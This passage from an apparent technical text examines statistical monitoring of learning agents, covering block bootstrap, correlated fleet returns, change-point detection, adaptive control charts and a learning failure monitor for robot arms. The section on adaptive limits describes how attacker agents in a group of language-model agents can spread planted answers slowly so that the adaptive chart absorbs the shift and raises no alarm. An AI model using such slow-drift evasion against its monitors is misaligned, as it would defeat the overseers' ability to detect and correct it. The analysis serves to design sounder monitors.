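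If the dependence between episodes fades as they get further apart, the analyst can resample blocks of consecutive episodes. In the example with a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring returns, blocks of ten episodes reduce the false alarm rate from 17% to about 6%. The rate stays above 5% because the bootstrap still breaks the dependence between one block and the next. Longer blocks create fewer breaks, but there are fewer of them to resample, since 300 reference episodes contain 30 separate blocks of ten and only six of fifty. If the dependence never fades, no block is long enough, and the analyst needs complete histories from several copies of the agent.

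The returns of agents that share an environment rise and fall together. If 100 delivery robots work in the same streets and their returns on a given day have a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9. The 100 returns then give about as much information about the mean as nine independent ones, and a nominal 5% one-sided test on the day's mean has a false alarm rate of 31%. The robots may also compete. If they share 1,000 parcels a day and the others take over a broken robot's share, the fleet still delivers 1,000 parcels, so the fault does not show in the mean.

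Resampling whole days, with all the robots together, gives the right limits for the fleet's mean. To find a broken robot, the operator can compare each robot with the others on the same day. This removes the effect of rain, but it also hides any fault that affects all the robots equally, such as a bad software update.

### A policy that is still learning

While an agent is learning, the distribution of its returns changes even when nothing is wrong. Suppose the reference returns average 100 and the agent later improves to 130. If a fault then lowers its average by 20, to 110, a test for returns below 100 does not raise an alarm. A test for change in either direction would have raised one when the agent improved.

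In language-model training, the tasks may change along with the policy. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) describes a training method that generates more responses for some prompts than others. It most often selected prompts of intermediate difficulty for the model at that time. With such a method, the mean reward may stay near the middle of its range even as the model improves, because the selected prompts get harder too. An operator could judge the model's progress better from its reward on a fixed set of test prompts.

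*Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* monitors returns during training with a detector called Patterns of Past Rewards (PPR). One agent, the speaker, sees the colour of the goal and sends a message to a second agent, the listener, which moves towards one of several landmarks. Training lasts 40,000 episodes of 25 steps each. At episode 20,000, either the landmarks change colour or the reward switches to a different landmark. There are three training runs for each type of change.

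PPR processes the returns in three stages. It averages the last eight returns, and then tracks how much this average moves:

V_e = β(R̄_e − R̄_{e−1})² + (1 − β)V_{e−1},

where R̄_e is the average after episode e and β is 2/3. Finally, KSWIN compares the last ten values of V with a sample of the 15 before them. The paper also runs KSWIN on the raw returns and on the averages alone. In the table, the first number in each cell is for the change of reward and the second for the change of colours.

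| Input to KSWIN | Alarms before the change | Episodes from the change to the next alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Raw returns | 0 and 0.3 | 18,424 and 4,178, each in only one run of three |
| Averages of eight returns | 298 and 300 | 104 and 52 |
| Full PPR | 10.7 and 8.3 | 251 and 262 |

KSWIN's significance level assumes independent values, but neighbouring averages share seven of their eight returns, so their correlation is 7/8 even if the returns are independent. The paper does not correct for this. It sets the threshold at √(−ln α/10), which is 0.92 for its α of 0.0002. If both samples contain ten values, as in the usual version of KSWIN, the distance between them is a multiple of 0.1, so an alarm requires a distance of 1. This means that the recent values must all lie above the sampled older values, or all lie below them. For i.i.d. values this happens about once in 92,000 tests, or 0.2 times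 in 20,000 episodes. The raw returns produce alarms at close to that rate, while the averages produce about 300.

Since the agents are learning, some of these alarms may reflect real changes in the policy. But the averages caused about as many alarms in the second half of training as in the first, so smoothing is probably the main cause. The averages raise an alarm roughly every 67 episodes whether or not the policy changes, which also explains why their delays look short.

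PPR has far fewer false alarms because its second stage removes most of the correlation that averaging introduces in the first. The change between neighbouring averages is (R_e − R_{e−8})/8, which depends on only two returns. If the returns are independent, these changes are correlated only when they are eight episodes apart. The formula for V then adds dependence, because each value keeps a share 1 − β of the previous one. In the experiments with changing colours, a share of 0 gave no false alarms and no detections, a share of 1/3 gave 8.3 false alarms, and a share of 1/2 gave 44.3. Raising the share from 1/3 to 1/2 also shortened the delay from 262 episodes to 142.

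PPR's delays of about 250 episodes are much shorter than the roughly 2,000 episodes that usually separate its false alarms, so it probably did detect the changes. However, the final settings were chosen using the same three runs on which the paper reports the results for the colour change. A fairer comparison would set each detector to the same false alarm rate on runs without a change, then measure the delays on new runs.

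### Limits that follow the agent

Another way to monitor a learning agent is to keep updating the reference data. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) compares fixed and adaptive control limits for a group of five language-model agents. Each agent has a memory of questions and answers and regularly asks the others questions. Of the 50 questions, 40 have permanent answers and 10 have answers that change over time, like the weather. Agents that never replace an old answer soon get only about 20% of those 10 right, so the group has to keep learning.

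The monitor sends all the agents the same questions at each time step and condenses their answers into one number describing the state of the group. A chart with fixed limits, based on 200 early steps, raises repeated false alarms as the group learns, but one that recalculates its 3-sigma limits from the latest 200 steps raises few.

Adaptive limits also adjust to a fault. Helm and colleagues prove that, after a permanent shift in the mean of i.i.d. data, a chart with a window of w points can detect the shift only during the next w points. After that, the window contains only shifted data, and the alarm probability returns to the false alarm rate. For example, if the mean shifts by one standard deviation and w is 200, a chart with fixed limits has a 99% chance of raising an alarm within 200 points. By a rough calculation, the adaptive chart's chance is only about 60%, and it would have a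 42% chance of raising an alarm in that time even if the mean had not shifted.

The paper's main theorem concerns a group in which some agents turn against the others and start giving planted answers. The attackers can spread the same expected number of bad answers over more windows. The more windows they use, the less the group's state moves within each one, and the alarm probability approaches the false alarm rate. If the mean moves by five standard deviations over 100 windows, it moves by only 0.05 per window, so a new point is on average 0.025 standard deviations from the mean of its own window. An adaptive CUSUM has the same weakness because its reference moves too.

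The theorem requires enough attackers and limits how far they can move the group. It also assumes the monitored number is i.i.d. in a healthy group, which Helm and colleagues admit is not true even in their simulation, though they believe the result extends to dependent data. The argument about absorption doesn't depend on bad intentions, so slow wear could escape an adaptive chart in the same way.

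The simulations mostly agree with the theorem. One agent began giving planted answers at step 400, eventually in 75% of its replies. When it reached that level within 10 steps, the adaptive chart raised several alarms in a row. When it took 800 steps, the chart's values stayed mostly within the limits, although the other agents' accuracy ended up lower than after the fast attack. In larger simulations, which replaced the language model with a simple program, 100 attackers among 100,000 agents planted their answer in the memories of 57% of the others without raising the alarm rate. But a slow attack can sometimes be detected. With a smaller set of questions, a single attacker reached every agent in groups of 1,000 or more, and alarms became 1.4 to 1.8 times as frequent.

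Helm and colleagues call this conflict a learning-security tradeoff. They conjecture that no monitor can both ignore all legitimate learning and catch every attacker.

### A monitor that learns from outcomes

Jadhav and colleagues propose a failure monitor for robot arms that also adapts, but it learns from whether each episode succeeded. After each episode, it refits only the last layer of a trained network. A penalty keeps that layer close to its original weights while there are few outcomes to learn from.

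In the simulations, the monitor first receives 200 normal episodes and then blocks of 60 in which the light, the objects or the camera may change, or the gripper may wear. On four of the five test sets, it ranked failures better than a frozen copy of itself, raising the AUROC by 0.02 to 0.05. On the fifth there was no clear difference. The wear appeared all at once at the start of a block, so the simulations didn't test the monitor on gradual wear.

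The benefit and drawback of learning are clearer in the recorded runs of real robot arms. The table gives the average AUROC for four robot policies before and after a switch to another task or policy version.

| Runs | Frozen monitor | Learning monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Before the switch | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| First 10 after the switch | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Runs 21 to 30 after the switch | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| All runs after the switch | 0.54 | 0.66 |

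When there was nothing to adapt to, learning from a few outcomes mostly added noise. Starting from scratch also wastes data. A monitor that discarded its old data exactly at the switch and refitted on the new runs reached 0.61. In the simulations, a monitor that reset itself whenever it detected a change did worse than the frozen one on every set of tasks.

The alarm threshold also adapts, but only successful episodes can change it. Jadhav and colleagues want false alarms in 10% of successful episodes, so they raise the threshold after a false alarm and lower it slightly after a success without one. On the tasks they used for design, this rule gave false alarms in 8% of successes and flagged 94% of failures. When they let every episode change the threshold, the monitor flagged only 29% of failures.

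The second rule fails because it holds the share of all episodes with an alarm at 10%. If 40% of episodes fail, it can flag at most a quarter of the failures, even with perfect predictions. As the robot fails more often, more alarms would be correct, but the rule raises the threshold and suppresses them. Under the first rule, the false alarm rate mostly stayed near its target, but it reached 19% to 37% when the lighting and the objects changed together.

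### What to keep fixed

Helm and colleagues' adaptive chart uses recent behavior as its baseline for what is normal. Jadhav and colleagues' monitor can update which signals it uses to predict failure, but the definition of failure stays fixed. This keeps the monitor from learning to treat a fault as normal, as long as the recorded outcomes are correct. When Jadhav and colleagues reversed a fifth of the outcomes at random, the AUROC fell by 0.01 to 0.04.

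Even with correct outcomes, the operator has to compare the failure rate with the reference data to find out whether the robot has got worse. In one set of simulated tasks, the failure rate was 26% under normal conditions and 62% when the light and the objects changed together. A test of the failure rate against 26% needs only about 14 episodes to detect that change with 90% power, provided the episodes are independent.

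If the operator has to refresh the reference data, they should compare each new version with the original as well as the previous one. Suppose the operator accepts a new reference whenever its mean return is within 0.2 standard deviations of the last. After ten refreshes, mean return may have fallen by two standard deviations without failing the check. A limit on the total distance from the original prevents this, but legitimate changes will eventually reach the limit too. Before accepting the new data, someone then has to find out why the agent changed.

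A frozen copy of a learning agent can help with that investigation. If the operator occasionally gives the agent and the copy the same tasks under the same conditions, a harder environment should lower the returns of both, while a mistake in learning lowers only the agent's.
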